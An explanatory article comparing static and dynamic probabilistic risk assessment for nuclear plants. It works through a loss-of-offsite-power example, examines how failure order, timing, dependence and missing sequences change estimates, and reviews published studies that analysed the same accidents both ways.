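# Does dynamic probabilistic risk assessment change risk conclusions enough to justify its cost?

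## What is the difference between static and dynamic PRA?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), called probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) in much of the world, is a structured estimate of what can go wrong in a system, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied it to American nuclear power plants, and in 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects those plants, formally committed to using it. Most nuclear PRAs are static, meaning that analysts define the possible accidents in advance as combinations of failures and use fixed assumptions about time. Dynamic PRA explicitly models how the system and the accident develop over time, usually by simulation.

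Both forms answer the same three questions, which Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, set out as the definition of a risk analysis. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? The answer is a list in which each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

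Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as "probability times consequence" because that equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. They also proposed adding a line to the scenario list for any that nobody has thought of, so that the analyst has to assign them a probability.

This definition doesn't specify how an analyst must describe a scenario. Nathan Siu makes this point in *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, in response to critics who think simulation is too detailed to count as PRA. Siu wrote the paper for NRC colleagues and describes himself in it as a supporter of the dynamic approach. Static and dynamic PRA differ in where the scenarios come from. In a static PRA, the analyst writes down the scenarios and then calculates, whereas in a dynamic PRA, the analyst writes rules for how the plant and its crew behave, and a simulator generates the scenarios from those rules.

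### A loss of power, analysed statically

A reactor needs electricity even after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps producing heat by radioactive decay and pumps must carry that heat away. The grid normally powers the pumps. If the grid connection fails, emergency diesel generators take over, and if they also fail, the plant is in a station blackout. Johnson and Ma (2024), in *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update*, put the average frequency of losing grid power in the United States at 0.0236 per year of reactor operation, or about once every 42 years per reactor. They note that such losses account for most of the risk from internal events at some plants.

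This example uses a simplified plant with two diesel generators, A and B, and one cooling pump that runs on the reactor's own steam and needs only batteries for its controls. The frequency of 0.0236 is real, and the other numbers are round ones chosen for illustration.

An event tree is a diagram that follows an initiating event, here the loss of the grid, through the success or failure of each safeguard in turn. This one has three safeguards: emergency power from the diesels, the steam-driven pump, and the return of mains power before the core overheats. Each needs a success criterion, the rule for what counts as working. Emergency power succeeds if at least one diesel runs for 24 hours, the required operating period, or mission time. Mains power must return within 8 hours if the steam-driven pump works and within 1 hour if it does not. Analysts usually calculate such limits beforehand by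 running a thermal-hydraulic code, a program that computes temperatures, pressures and coolant flow, on a few representative cases.

The probability that both diesels fail comes from a fault tree, which breaks one failure into the combinations of smaller failures that cause it. At the top stands "no emergency power", which requires A and B to fail together. Below it, each diesel can fail in any of four ways, the ones that Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, tracks for American plants:

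- It does not start (0.003).
- It starts but does not take its load and run through the first hour (0.004).
- It stops later in the mission (0.001 per hour over the remaining 23 hours, so 0.023).
- It is out of service for maintenance (0.010).

These add up to 0.040 for each diesel. A shared fault, such as bad fuel in both tanks, can also disable both diesels at once (0.0005).

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic failures that is just enough to cause the unwanted outcome, such as "A does not start and B stops at some point in the mission." Each diesel can fail in four ways, which makes sixteen pairs. The plant's rules forbid servicing both diesels at once, so fifteen pairs remain. The shared fault is a cut set by itself. The fifteen pairs contribute 0.0016 − 0.0001 = 0.0015 and the shared fault adds 0.0005, for a total of 0.0020. An importance measure, a number that ranks how much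 each component or action contributes to the risk, would put the shared fault near the top because it supplies a quarter of the total.

The event tree has five sequences. It uses failure probabilities of 0.0020 for the diesels and 0.05 for the steam-driven pump. The probability that the power is still off is 0.60 after 1 hour and 0.10 after 8 hours.

| Emergency power | Steam-driven pump | Mains power returns in time | Frequency per year | Outcome |
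|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | not needed | not needed | 2.4 × 10⁻² | Safe |
| Fails | Works | Yes, within 8 hours | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Safe |
| Fails | Works | No | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Core damage |
| Fails | Fails | Yes, within 1 hour | 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ | Safe |
| Fails | Fails | No | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | Core damage |

The frequencies of the two sequences that end in core damage add up to 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or about one accident in 170,000 years. A full PRA repeats this calculation for every initiating event and adds the results to get the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year. A PRA that stops there is called Level 1. Level 2 also estimates the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 adds the harm outside the plant.

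The conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage once the grid has failed, is 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ divided by 0.0236, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 4,000). The NRC computes the same quantity after real incidents to judge how serious they were. When unit 1 of the South Texas plant lost offsite power on 24 July 2024, the NRC calculated 4 × 10⁻⁶. That is far below the figure for the imaginary plant, which has fewer ways of cooling its core than a real one.

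Some of these numbers describe equipment, while others, such as the mission time, are conventions. Shortening the mission time from 24 hours to 8, with the shared fault unchanged, lowers the probability of losing both diesels from 0.0020 to about 0.0010. Ma reports diesel reliability for an 8-hour mission, while earlier editions of the same study judged degraded diesels by whether they would have lasted 24 hours.

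### The same accident as a dynamic event tree

A dynamic event tree starts from the same loss of the grid, but the analyst does not list the sequences in advance. The analyst supplies a model of the plant, often in a thermal-hydraulic code such as RELAP5-3D or MELCOR, and branching rules that specify what can fail or be done, when, and with what probability. The simulator runs the plant model forward in time. Whenever a rule applies, it copies the plant's current state and continues the simulation with one copy for each possible outcome. In *Dynamic PRA Prospects for the Nuclear Industry*, Wiltbank and Palmer identify three differences from an ordinary event tree: branches can depend on time or on a physical quantity such as pressure, new branches can appear during the calculation, and the same event can occur more than once.

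Suppose diesel A is in maintenance when the grid fails, and diesel B starts. B could stop at any moment in the next 24 hours, but the analyst can simulate only a finite number of failure times. The analyst therefore divides the day into three blocks and lets B fail at hour 4, 12 or 20, with a probability of about 0.008 each time. At hour 4 the simulation splits into two copies, one in which B keeps running and one in which it stops and the batteries start to drain. By then the fuel is producing less heat than it did just after shutdown, so the water around it boils away more slowly.

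The simulation splits again half an hour later, depending on whether the crew switches off inessential equipment to save the batteries. If they do, the simulator calculates how much longer the steam-driven pump's controls will work. Further splits represent grid power returning at different times. Each history ends when power is back with the core intact, or when the fuel's metal cladding exceeds its temperature limit. The probability of a history is the product of the branch probabilities along it. Adding up the probabilities of the histories that end in core damage and multiplying by 0.0236 gives a core damage frequency for this accident, the same kind of result as the static tree gives.

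If B stops at hour 4 and the grid returns at hour 10, the static tree counts the sequence as core damage, because B has failed its 24-hour mission and the power is still off at hour 8. In the simulation, the plant runs for six hours on batteries and the steam-driven pump, and the core is undamaged. The static result here is conservative, meaning that it overstates the risk. An analyst could remove the discrepancy without a simulator by adding a branch for diesels that fail late. A static tree can also understate the risk, for example by treating repairing a diesel and restoring the grid connection as independent when the plant has too few people to do both at once. Siu notes that dependencies of this sort were prominent in the accidents at Fukushima Dai-ichi.

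Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory simulated a station blackout of this kind on a simplified pressurised water reactor, using a program called RAVEN to manage the branching and the code RELAP-7 to compute the physics. According to Wiltbank and Palmer, they varied the time needed to recover a diesel generator and the temperature at which the cladding fails. Spacing the branch points evenly in probability produced 37 branches and 18 complete histories, while spacing them evenly in the values of the two variables produced 31 branches and 15 histories. So the shape of a dynamic event tree depends partly on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities and on the rule used to divide them.

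The result of a dynamic PRA also depends on which branches the analyst discards. RAVEN drops a branch once its probability becomes negligible, to keep the number of simulations manageable. Parhizkar (2022) reports in *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that such cut-offs led an early dynamic method to underestimate failure probabilities, since the small probabilities of many discarded branches can add up.

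The alternative to branching is direct simulation, in which the computer draws all the failure and repair times at random, simulates the accident, and then repeats the process with new draws. This is simpler to program but inefficient when the outcomes of interest are rare. With the example's conditional core damage probability of 1 in 4,000, an analyst would need about 4,000 runs to see one core damage accident on average, and hundreds of thousands for a steady estimate. Siu reports that most researchers on dynamic PRA for nuclear plants use dynamic event trees, whereas analysts in other fields seem to favour direct simulation.

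### How static PRA already handles time

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment Research*, time enters a dynamic PRA explicitly and a static one implicitly, through assumptions and success criteria. Siu also says that a static PRA includes time, and the 8-hour and 1-hour limits in the example above support him. Some writing gives the mistaken impression that a static PRA leaves time out entirely. Wiltbank and Palmer, for instance, write that there is "not really any accounting for time dependent effects", such as when an operator acts.

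Siu lists the parts of a static PRA that already model how events unfold over time. Analysts use thermal-hydraulic calculations to set the success criteria. Fire analysts model how a fire grows, how long the crew needs to put it out and how the plant responds meanwhile. Analysts also estimate the chance that operators complete urgent actions in time, and they model how an accident progresses after core damage. Siu even classes the Level 3 calculation of harm outside the plant as a form of dynamic PRA, although hardly anyone calls it that.

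The recovery of power is the clearest case. The analyst takes a probability distribution for the required time (how long it takes to restore power) and a single estimate of the available time (how long there is before recovery comes too late). The probability of failure is the chance that the required time exceeds the available time. Johnson and Ma use past outages to produce separate distributions for different causes. The grid supply returned after 3.57 hours on average when the grid itself was at fault, and after more than 44 hours when weather was. A static analysis that treats these causes separately already captures a good deal of the effect of timing on this accident. Eide, Gentillon and colleagues (2005) had earlier analysed both outage records from 1986 to 2004 and the core damage risk from station blackout in a study for the NRC.

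Static trees can represent timing in more detail. Siu reproduces one for a weather-related loss of power at a boiling water reactor. It has four time windows for recovery, because early actions, such as securing more water or saving the batteries, give the crew more time for later ones. Siu acknowledges that four windows are an approximation. The tree omits gradual changes, such as in the amount of water left in a storage tank, and competition between tasks for the same staff.

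Static PRA accounts for time more than its critics allow, and dynamic PRA can be much simpler than its reputation suggests. Siu gives the example of a power recovery model that he and a colleague published in 1986 for the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. It includes two diesel generators, batteries that begin to drain only when their own diesel fails, and simultaneous repairs to the diesels and the grid connection. It contains no thermal-hydraulic code. An engineer who knew the plant's electrical system but had little simulation experience built it in a general-purpose simulation language, and Siu calls the effort relatively straightforward. People in the field usually use "dynamic PRA" to mean the elaborate version, in which physics, equipment and operators all interact, and Siu thinks this habit has shaped the argument over whether the method is practical.

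### Origins, and the question of worth

Dynamic PRA grew out of work on fast reactors, which sustain their chain reaction with fast neutrons and commonly use liquid sodium as coolant. In 1981 A. Amendola and G. Reina published a method for following many accident sequences through a physical model of the plant. French analysts applied related methods to the cooling system of the Creys-Malville fast reactor in 1982. In 1984 the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, issued Amendola and Reina's method as a software package, DYLAM-1. It was meant to generate every path that could follow from an initial event, with probabilities that change over time.

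In the 1990s researchers added control room crews to dynamic models. A 1993 dynamic event tree for a ruptured steam generator tube coupled a model of the operating crew to a simple model of the plant, and the Accident Dynamics Simulator followed in 1996. Parhizkar describes later versions of the simulator that model how a crew gathers information, decides and acts, with separate roles for a decision maker, an action taker and a consultant. Researchers modeled crews because static methods have great difficulty representing decisions like those at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where operators cut back or switched off safety equipment partly because of what the plant was doing or had been doing.

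After forty years of development, it is still unsettled whether dynamic PRA is worth its cost. Siu, an advocate of the method, knew of no decision about an American nuclear plant at the time he wrote that rested on the dynamic tools then under development. He accepts that the need for more realism depends on the decision. A deliberately pessimistic assumption, such as giving a pump no credit for the hours it ran before it failed, can be good enough for choosing a design, though it may discourage a plant from preparing for situations in which those hours would matter. Advocates, he writes, have to show that dynamic tools add something to decisions that static PRA already informs, at an acceptable cost. They therefore need to establish how far a dynamic estimate differs from a competent static one, and whether a difference that large would change a decision.

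## How far apart can the two answers be in principle?

A dynamic model and a static model that rest on the same assumptions should give nearly the same answer. Siu says that a dynamic model may be overkill for simple problems, but its results should still be comparable with the static ones. In the loss-of-power example, if the simulator keeps the static tree's failure probabilities and success criteria, and gives a diesel that stops early no credit for the hours it ran, the result is again 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year, because the simulator is evaluating the same event tree in more steps. A real gap between the two answers arises when one model makes an assumption that the other drops.

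Gaps can also come from the simulator's numerical settings. Dang and Karanki (2014), in *Modeling Operator Actions in Integrated Deterministic-Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, simulated a medium-sized pipe break, after which the crew must switch the emergency pumps from a storage tank to the water that has collected in the reactor building. They gave the crew's decision time a median of 6 minutes and a 95th percentile of 12 minutes. They divided this distribution into intervals in five ways and simulated the crew as acting at the latest time in each interval. For breaks 2 to 4.5 inches wide, seven intervals gave a conditional core damage probability of 0.0023. Four intervals, with the last one starting at the 95th percentile, gave 0.053, 23.5 times as high, because the simulation then treated the slowest 5% of crews as never acting.

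Moving the last boundary out to the 99.99th percentile removed that error but created another for breaks of 4.5 to 6.5 inches. A crew at the 99.99th percentile acted too late to save the core, so the calculation counted every crew slower than the 95th percentile as a failure, and the result was 16.7 times too high. All of these calculations used the same crew behaviour.

The direction of the gap matters as well as its size. A conservative error overstates the risk and mostly costs money. Schilling (2015) warns in his thesis, *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization*, that imprecise fault trees can lead engineers to overly complex and expensive designs. A non-conservative error understates the risk and can leave a hazard without protection.

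Correcting a non-conservative error can change the total much more than correcting a conservative one. If one sequence supplies 10% of the calculated core damage frequency, correcting a conservative error in it can lower the total by at most 10%. But if the sequence is really 30 times more frequent than calculated, correcting the error raises the total almost fourfold.

### When only one order of failures does harm

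In a static fault tree, an AND gate is true when all its inputs have failed, in any order, but sometimes only one order is dangerous. PTC's *SAE Gates and Order-Dependent Events*, part of a manual for fault tree software, gives the example of a monitor that watches an electronic circuit. If the circuit fails first, the monitor raises the alarm and the accident does not happen. If the monitor fails first, its failure may go unnoticed until the next check, and the circuit can then fail without warning.

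Suppose that *n* safeguards fail independently, that their failure times follow the same distribution, and that each fails during the period of interest with probability *q*. Harm follows only if they fail in one particular order. The static answer is *q*ⁿ. The safeguards can fail in *n*! orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and because the safeguards are interchangeable, every order is equally likely. The true probability is therefore *q*ⁿ/*n*!, and the static answer is too high by a factor of *n*!. For *q* = 0.01:

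| Number of safeguards | Static answer | True probability | Static answer too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 |
| 4 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 24 |

This error is always conservative, because the cases where the safeguards fail in the dangerous order are a subset of the cases where they all fail. In this setting, the largest error that order can cause is a factor of *n*!. If *k* of the orders are dangerous, the static answer is too high by a factor of *n*!/*k*. MathPages' *Required Order Factors* works through an example with five components and partial restrictions on their order. Of the 120 orders, 14 meet the restrictions, so the static answer is too high by a factor of about 9.

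Schilling derives the same factor for components with different failure rates, as long as their failure probabilities are small. Over a period much shorter than its expected life, a component is about equally likely to fail at any moment, whatever its failure rate. According to MathPages, this approximation holds up to a failure probability of about 0.01. In the five-component example, counting orders gives a multiplier of 0.117, and the exact calculation for a period of 1,000 hours gives 0.116. Over 50,000 hours, some of the components have a 39% chance of failing, and counting orders is wrong by only about a quarter. The exact multiplier is then 0.093 if the components that must fail last are the less reliable ones and 0.144 if they are the more reliable ones.

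The multiplier changes much more when some failures last longer than others before repair. If component 1 must fail before component 2, and their failures last for τ₁ and τ₂, MathPages gives the multiplier as τ₁/(τ₁ + τ₂). If component 1 is a monitor that technicians check every 1,000 hours, and component 2 is a circuit they repair within 10 hours, the multiplier is 1,000/1,010, or 0.99. The static answer is then almost exactly right, because when both are down, the monitor's hidden failure nearly always came first. If the opposite order were the dangerous one, the multiplier would be 0.01 and the static answer would be about 100 times too high. So *n*! is a limit only when the safeguards are exposed for the same length of time.

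In Schilling's example of a small power supply, the order of failures matters in only part of the tree. A source feeds the load through path A, and a switch moves the load to path B if A fails. A broken switch does harm only if it breaks before A fails. Over 400 hours, the exact probability of losing power is 9.59 × 10⁻⁷. A static tree that ignores the order gives 1.36 × 10⁻⁶, which is 1.4 times the exact value. It overstates the contribution from the combination of switch and path A by a factor of 2, but order doesn't affect the rest of the total.

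A cruder static tree, in which any failure of the switch cuts the power, gives 2.0 × 10⁻³, about 2,000 times too high. Most of that error comes from describing the system incorrectly, which an analyst could fix without modelling time. Schilling also built a dynamic fault tree that gave a result 8% too low, because the software applied the switch rule to a pair of failures whose order didn't matter.

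Since the 1970s, analysts have been able to account for the order of failures with static methods. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Priority-AND Failure Logic* (Fussell, Aber and Rahl, 1976) gives an exact formula for failures that must occur in sequence, and an approximate one that works with existing fault tree methods. In aviation, the safety assessment guideline ARP4761 lets analysts multiply the result by an order factor to make it less conservative, according to PTC's *Sequencing AND Gate (SAE Fault Trees Only)*.

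### When a crew races against the clock

An urgent action fails when its required time, *T*, exceeds its available time, *W*. If the analyst fixes the available time at a single value *w*, as in the power recovery calculation, the failure probability is the part of the distribution of *T* that lies beyond *w*:

P(T > w) = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = w to ∞

Here f is the probability density of the required time. In reality the available time also varies, for example with the size of a leak. If the two times are independent, the calculation becomes:

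P(T > W) = ∫ f(t) G(t) dt, from t = 0 to ∞

G(t) is the probability that the available time is shorter than t. The integral covers every possible required time, weighting each by the probability that the crew has less time available.

Suppose both times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The required time has a median of 20 minutes and a σ (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 0.5, so nine crews in ten take between about 9 and 46 minutes. This spread is plausible, since the decision times that Dang and Karanki assumed correspond to a σ of about 0.42. The available time has a median of 45 minutes and a σ of 0.3. For lognormal times the integral has a simple solution:

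P(T > W) = 1 − Φ( ln(45/20) / √(0.5² + 0.3²) ) = 1 − Φ(1.39) ≈ 0.08

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A cautious analyst might fix the available time at 30 minutes, although the actual time is shorter than that in only about 9% of cases. That gives 0.21, which is 2.5 times the correct value. Fixing it at the median of 45 minutes gives 0.05, which is too low because the crews who run out of time often had less than the median.

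Dang and Karanki describe classical PSA as using a lower bound for the available time, but Suh (2021) describes Level 1 PSA as using a best-estimate value. The direction of the error therefore depends on which value the analyst used.

The size of the error depends on how much time the crew has to spare. The table repeats the calculation for a median available time of two hours, with σ unchanged and the lower bound moved in proportion, to 80 minutes:

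| Treatment of the available time | Median of 45 minutes | Median of 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the lower bound | 0.21 | 0.0028 |
| Full distribution | 0.08 | 0.0011 |
| Fixed at the median | 0.05 | 0.00017 |

With two hours to spare, using the lower bound still overstates the probability by a factor of about 2.6. Using the median understates it by a factor of about 6, up from 1.6. Rare failures mostly happen when a slow crew has an unusually short window. Fixing the window at its median excludes those cases, so it understates the probability most for the actions that look safest.

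Some analysts also replace the required time with a single value. According to *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, that value is typically the mean, the maximum or the 95th percentile, and using it can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions. In the example, the mean required time is 23 minutes and the 95th percentile is 45.5 minutes. If the available time is fixed at 45 minutes, using the mean implies that the crew always succeeds, while using the 95th percentile implies that it always fails.

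The two times may also depend on each other. A larger leak drains the reactor faster and gives the crew more alarms to sort through, so the required time tends to be long when the available time is short. With a correlation of −0.5 between their logarithms, the failure probability in the 45-minute example rises from 0.08 to 0.12, while a correlation of +0.5 lowers it to 0.03. Siu gives the general formula for dependent times, which uses their joint distribution.

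None of this requires a simulation of the plant if the analyst can estimate the distributions. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes an NRC method for estimating human error that combines both distributions, and NRC staff have applied it to the agency's static plant models. Knowing what the distributions look like is harder, and the NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to collect expert advice on this.

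### When one failure makes the next more likely

Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only when the failures are independent. Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability 0.01. Multiplying gives a static answer of 0.0001. But if the failure of one raises the other's failure probability to 0.3, for instance because they share a room that has flooded, the probability of losing both is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, so the static answer is 30 times too low.

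In general, the static answer is too low by a factor of *r*/*q*, where *r* is the probability that the other safeguard fails once one has failed. In the worst case the two always fail together, so *r* = 1 and the factor is 1/*q*, or 100 in this example. With three safeguards the worst case is 1/*q*², or 10,000. The error can therefore be largest for the most reliable equipment, where the static estimates are smallest. Dependence can also make the static answer too high. If one failure alerts the crew and halves the probability of the next, the static answer is twice the correct one.

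Static PRA has standard ways to represent dependence, such as the shared fault in the loss-of-power example. For human errors, analysts following an NRC guide look for relationships between two errors, and where they find partial dependence, they use the guide's method to calculate a higher probability for the later one. An analyst who uses these methods well will not be wrong by a factor of 30 on a dependence they know about.

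Dependence is harder to represent when it changes during the accident. Suppose a plant has 8 hours to restore power, either by repairing a diesel or by reconnecting the grid. Each job takes 4 hours on average, and the chance of finishing it in the next hour is the same however long the work has already taken. With a team on each job, the probability that both are unfinished after 8 hours is e⁻² × e⁻² = 0.018. With only enough people for one job, the probability that power is not restored is e⁻² = 0.135, about seven times higher. An analyst can put either number into a static tree. But the number of people available may depend on whether there is also a fire to fight or a pump to connect, and each combination needs its own branch. Siu thinks simulation suits FLEX, the American strategies for portable emergency equipment, for the related reason that they involve several actions outside the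 control room, some in sequence and others in parallel.

### When a sequence is missing from the tree

Order, timing and dependence all change the frequencies of sequences already in the model. If the analyst omits a sequence, the model in effect gives it a frequency of zero, so the error in that frequency cannot be expressed as a ratio. If the plant in the loss-of-power example had an omitted path to core damage with a frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, its true core damage frequency would be 2.7 times the calculated one, and the analyst could not detect the omission from the calculation.

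Such omissions have happened. According to Siu, the Reactor Safety Study analyzed fire only after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and that analysis was quick and limited. Siu thinks perhaps the most important long-standing gap in current PRAs is operators deliberately disabling safety equipment, as they did at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

A dynamic model can produce sequences that its modellers did not foresee. If the rules for the crew include a reason to stop a pump, such as a misleading water level, the simulation will produce accidents in which the crew stops it. But the simulator can only combine mechanisms that somebody has put into it, and Siu warns that a model with important mechanisms missing will underestimate the risk. At one plant, a worker stepped on a gas line to reach something higher up and broke it, causing an explosion and a fire. A simulation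 could include that event only if the modellers had included the gas line and thought of someone standing on it.

Siu points out that the statistical models of shared failures in current PRAs include events that a modeller working from physical mechanisms might not recognise. An analyst who replaces such a model with a simulation of known mechanisms could get a lower estimate just because the simulation omits those events. A dynamic result that is lower than the static one is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

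### How the gaps compare with uncertainty in the data

The failure probabilities used in a PRA are uncertain. Analysts usually describe this uncertainty with an error factor, which is the 95th percentile of an estimate divided by its median. Error factors of 3 to 10 are common for equipment. If a component has an estimated failure probability of 0.01 and an error factor of 3, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.03.

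Identical safeguards usually share the same data, so if the estimate for one is too low, it is too low for all of them. If each safeguard has an error factor of 3, the product for n safeguards has an error factor of 3ⁿ, which is 9 for two safeguards, 27 for three and 81 for four. Ignoring order gives corresponding errors of 2, 6 and 24, which do not exceed the data uncertainty until there are seven safeguards in a row. The time-window errors in the example, between 1.6 and 6, are about the size of the uncertainty in a single failure probability. The dependence error of 30 is larger than the factor of 9 for two safeguards, but it would be within the factor of 100 if each had an error factor of 10.

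A gap smaller than the data uncertainty can still matter. Data uncertainty can make the estimate too high or too low, and it affects static and dynamic models alike if they use the same data. But ignoring the order of events raises the static answer by the same factor whatever the true failure probability is.

Dependence and missing sequences can therefore change the answer most, and they usually make the static estimate too low. Timing comes next, especially for actions with a comfortable margin, and order generally matters least. Once an analyst has noticed one of these effects, a static model can often include it through an order factor, a distribution for the available time, a conditional probability or an extra branch. The advantage of simulation is that it can capture effects that nobody noticed and those that interact in too many combinations to enter by hand. Studies that have analysed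 the same accident both ways can show how often such effects change the result for a real plant.

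## How much did the estimated risk change when the same accident was analysed both ways?

In most published comparisons, the dynamic estimate is lower than the static one, by anything from 1% to a factor of several hundred. The size of the gap depends mostly on how closely the researchers matched the two models. When they gave both models the same information about the accident, the totals were usually within about 12% of each other. Some researchers instead took the static figure from someone else's earlier study, which differed from the dynamic model in much more than its treatment of time. Most of the gaps in those comparisons are tenfold or more.

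### Comparisons with an earlier static study

In a pressurised water reactor, thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators separate the radioactive water that cools the core from the clean water that turns to steam. If a tube ruptures, radioactive water leaks into the steam side and can escape through relief valves. The crew has to identify the damaged steam generator, isolate it, and lower the reactor's pressure until the leak stops.

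Acosta and Siu (1993), in *Dynamic event trees in accident sequence analysis*, built the tube-rupture model mentioned in the first section. It tracked what the crew believed had happened and which procedure the crew was following. In principle, the plant could move into any of about 96 million states at each time step, but cut-offs and simplifying assumptions reduced the analysis to roughly 200 scenarios. Acosta and Siu then compared their results for two bad outcomes with those in the published PRAs of two American plants, Seabrook and Sequoyah.

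The first outcome is that the damaged steam generator overfills and releases radioactive water. The dynamic model estimated its probability, given a rupture, at 4.3 × 10⁻³, about 12 times lower than Seabrook's 5.0 × 10⁻². Sequoyah's estimate was 1.1 × 10⁻² before analysts counted the crew's recovery actions and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ afterwards, so the dynamic estimate was 27 times higher than Sequoyah's final one. The second outcome is the failure of "bleed and feed", an emergency cooling method in which the crew opens a relief valve and pumps in cold water. The dynamic estimate of 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ was 46 times lower than Seabrook's and 88 times lower than Sequoyah's.

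Acosta and Siu attribute the lower figures to recovery steps in the written procedures, which their model follows and conventional analyses may leave out. They warn that a direct comparison is difficult, because the studies differ in scope and their own branch probabilities are very uncertain. The two static studies' estimates for overfilling differ by a factor of more than 300. Those estimates aren't equivalent either, because Sequoyah's analysts assumed that core damage would follow and Seabrook's did not. The dynamic model also had faults that would make its estimate too low. It left out equipment that fails after starting, and it underestimated the pressure in the damaged steam generator, and therefore how often a relief valve would open and perhaps stick.

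In *Application of Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assessment Approach for Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*, Lee, Kim and Heo (2017) studied a tube rupture that happened at a Korean plant during a shutdown. They took the times of six crew actions from the incident record, gave each a spread of 10%, and simulated 30 combinations of early, late and skipped actions, 18 of which ended in core damage. The total conditional core damage probability was 1.759 × 10⁻⁴. An earlier static study of the same event, which adapted a full-power plant model, gave 2.261 × 10⁻³, about 13 times as high.

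According to Lee and colleagues, the static model leaves out the crew's successful actions, and the dynamic model leaves out failures of the safety systems. The first omission raises the static estimate and the second lowers the dynamic one, so both widen the gap. The dynamic total may also be too low because they assumed that their 30 cases stood for every combination of action timings. They divided the timing of each of the six actions into seven regions, which allows 7⁶, or about 118,000, combinations. Timing also mattered little, because the core survived whenever the crew performed all the actions, however early or late. The result therefore depends mainly on the probability of skipping a step, which an ordinary event tree can represent.

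Lee and colleagues class the static result as red and the dynamic result as white on the NRC's four-colour scale of safety significance, which would be a large change for a regulator. But both results would be red under the NRC's usual criterion for a red inspection finding, an increase in annual core damage frequency of more than 10⁻⁴.

*Evolving PSA Methodologies*, a conference paper by Akmali, Plana and Sher for the International Atomic Energy Agency, appears at first to show the opposite. According to the abstract, core damage frequency "increases significantly when accounting for dynamic factors". The paper analyses the BWRX-300, a small reactor design that relies on natural circulation to cool the core after an accident. It uses dynamic fault trees, which add gates for the order of failures, spare components and dependences to an ordinary fault tree. The tree for the cooling system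 has 154 basic events and 39 dynamic gates. The result was calculated with probability models, not accident simulations.

The numbers in the paper do not support that statement. Akmali and colleagues' dynamic analysis gave a core damage frequency of 1.996 × 10⁻⁸ per year, and the earlier static analysis they cite gave 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, about six times as high. The figures are not comparable, because the dynamic one covers only loss-of-coolant accidents and the static one covers a wider range of initiating events. Akmali and colleagues did show that the cooling system becomes more likely to fail as the reactor ages. They also added failure modes such as valve rupture, and higher failure rates after the accident begins, but a static tree can include these too. Without a static calculation for loss-of-coolant accidents alone, the paper does not show whether dynamic analysis raises or lowers the estimated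 risk.

### Comparisons by one team on one plant

The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, made a closer comparison for medium-sized pipe breaks, between 2 and 8 inches, at the closed Zion plant in the United States. The plant's low-pressure pumps can inject water only after the pressure has dropped. A larger break loses water faster but also lowers the pressure sooner, so these pumps can start earlier. The estimated risk can therefore depend heavily on which break size is used to represent the whole range. In Karanki, Kim and Dang (2015), choosing 6 inches instead of 7 changed the estimated core damage frequency by a factor of ten.

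In *Quantification of Dynamic Event Trees*, Karanki and Dang (2016) grouped the breaks by size and used dynamic simulations to build a static event tree. The static tree gave a core damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Adding up the simulated histories directly gave 6 × 10⁻⁷, one-fifth as much. The institute attributes the reduction to conservative assumptions in the static tree, which has to represent many histories with a few limiting ones. This is better evidence than the tube-rupture studies because the same researchers built both models from the same simulations. Karanki and Dang call their results "case-specific".

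Settings inside the dynamic model can change the estimate by more than this factor of five. The calculations by Dang and Karanki in the previous section concern the same accident. For breaks up to 6.5 inches, their most detailed version gives a total core damage frequency of 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year, close to the later dynamic result. When the crew's decision time is divided into only four intervals, the total can be 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, about the same as the static tree's, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, nearly five times higher. The reduction is probably real because the detailed version is more accurate, although the studies cover slightly different break sizes. But a team with less computing time could have used four intervals and concluded that dynamic analysis changed nothing, or that it raised the estimated risk. Karanki, Dang and colleagues (2018) likewise found in *A comparison of dynamic event tree methods*,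 a study of a chemical reactor, that the accuracy of the estimate depends on which dynamic event tree method the analyst chooses.

The largest gap comes from *Dynamic and Classic PSA Plant Model Comparison* (Berchtold and Eraerds, 2023), a study by GRS, a German nuclear safety research organisation. It analyses a leak from a fire-fighting water pipe inside the reactor building. Water enters at about 500 cubic metres per hour, and at 1,274 cubic metres it submerges the pumps that remove heat from the reactor after shutdown. The static event tree has three steps: sensors detect the leak, the control room diagnoses it, and staff close a valve. Two standard programs, RiskSpectrum and SAPHIRE, both gave a flooding probability of 1.71 × 10⁻³ given the leak when run with this tree. GRS's own dynamic program, MCDET, gave about 5.0 × 10⁻⁶, some 340 times lower.

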